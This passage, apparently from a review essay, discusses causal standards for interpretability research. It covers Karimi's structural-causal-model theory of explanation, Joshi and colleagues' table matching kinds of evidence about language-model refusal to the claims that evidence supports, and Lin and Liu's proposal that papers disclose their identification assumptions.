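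Someone who has the complete SCM does not need to assume that there are no unmeasured confounders, since an SCM with dependent noise also determines the answers to all causal questions. The assumption matters when researchers have to infer the model from data, but there it excludes a typical cause of shortcuts, such as a photo source that nobody recorded.

Karimi responds to some of this in advance. He calls the theorems a normative ideal and compares M to the best possible classifier, another limit that nobody expects to reach. He accepts that his approach replaces the hard problem of explanation with the hard problem of causal discovery, whose obstacles include hidden common causes, small samples and graphs that fit the data equally well. In practice, he recommends partial causal models and grants that correlational explanations may be enough for detecting patterns or biases. On this reading,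 the theorems define a target but do not show that an explanation produced without M has failed.

Karimi also discusses the view that SCMs are the wrong tool for representing how people explain things. People understand physical events in terms of objects, forces and properties such as mass. They ask what would have happened if an object had not been there, or if a reasonable person had acted differently, and such questions are hard to express with a fixed list of variables. Karimi suggests adding more abstract layers to SCMs but says this is still an open area of research. Critics think probabilistic programs or ideas from cognitive science may work better. Karimi himself writes that even a perfect SCM of pixels would be unhelpful until someone translated it into familiar concepts, although by his definition its answers would be accurate and complete.

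### Which claims the evidence supports

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) more modestly proposes keeping causal claims within what an experiment can show. It applies Pearl's three levels to research on language models, using the example of refusal, when a model declines a harmful request.

| Evidence | What it supports | What it does not support |
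| --- | --- | --- |
| Activations in a layer predict whether the model refuses | Refusal can be read off from this layer | The layer computes refusal |
| Replacing the activations changes how often the model refuses | This intervention affects refusal on the tested prompts | This is *the* mechanism, or the effect extends to new attacks |
| For one prompt, a different activation would have led to refusal | The change would have worked in this run | It would work for other prompts |

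Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable in current studies. This view seems too pessimistic for claims about activations, because a researcher can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed and any randomness held fixed. It is more plausible for claims about concepts, because researchers may not know which activations to change, or by how much, to alter only the concept.

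They also warn against inferring necessity from sufficiency. If replacing the values of some neurons changes an answer, those neurons are sufficient to change it, but replacing others might have the same effect. The example of the dog's head and body shows the same problem in the input.

In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. The figure depends on how they interpreted verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which many authors may use loosely. They attribute the mismatch between claims and evidence to the field's immature terminology and do not conclude that the findings are unreliable.

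Other researchers prefer to judge interpretability by whether it helps with well-chosen practical tasks. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would fail in the intended use. Their objection has some force because networks that had learned ink hue passed every test on observed images, but it matters less when the test task closely resembles the intended use.

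Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* that researchers should state the conditions under which their evidence supports a causal conclusion. For interchange interventions, one condition is that the correspondence found is genuine and not an artifact of the search. Sutter and colleagues showed that this condition can fail. Sparse autoencoders break a network's activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Attributing behavior to individual features also assumes that the breakdown is not arbitrary. Later work found that about a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data.

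Lin and Liu support their proposal with an audit. One coder examined ten papers and found none with a section on such assumptions. Five of the ten treated a performance measure as support for a causal claim without stating what else had to hold, and three did so in part. Two coders then assessed 30 papers and also found no such section, but this adds almost nothing to the first result because they saw only titles, abstracts and basic publication details, not the main text. Either 19 or 26 of the 30 papers were counted as substituting a performance measure for a statement of assumptions, depending on how the researchers resolved disagreements. Lin and Liu chose the original ten papers deliberately and do not claim to estimate how common the practice is.

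Under the proposed rule, a paper should say in its abstract whether it makes a causal claim, name the strategy that supports the claim, and list the assumptions in a numbered section. For each central assumption, it should test the assumption, analyze what happens if it is violated, or describe a finding that would count against it. Finally, the paper should discuss how its conclusions would change if the assumptions were false.

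Lin and Liu discuss the objection that such sections could become boilerplate, and want reviewers to distinguish real tests from checklists. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues describe two papers that reached conflicting conclusions about the same behavior in a network. A third study found that both were partly correct but that their methods differed too much for a direct comparison. If both papers had stated their assumptions, readers might have seen earlier that the two were not testing the same thing, although this would not have shown which paper was right.
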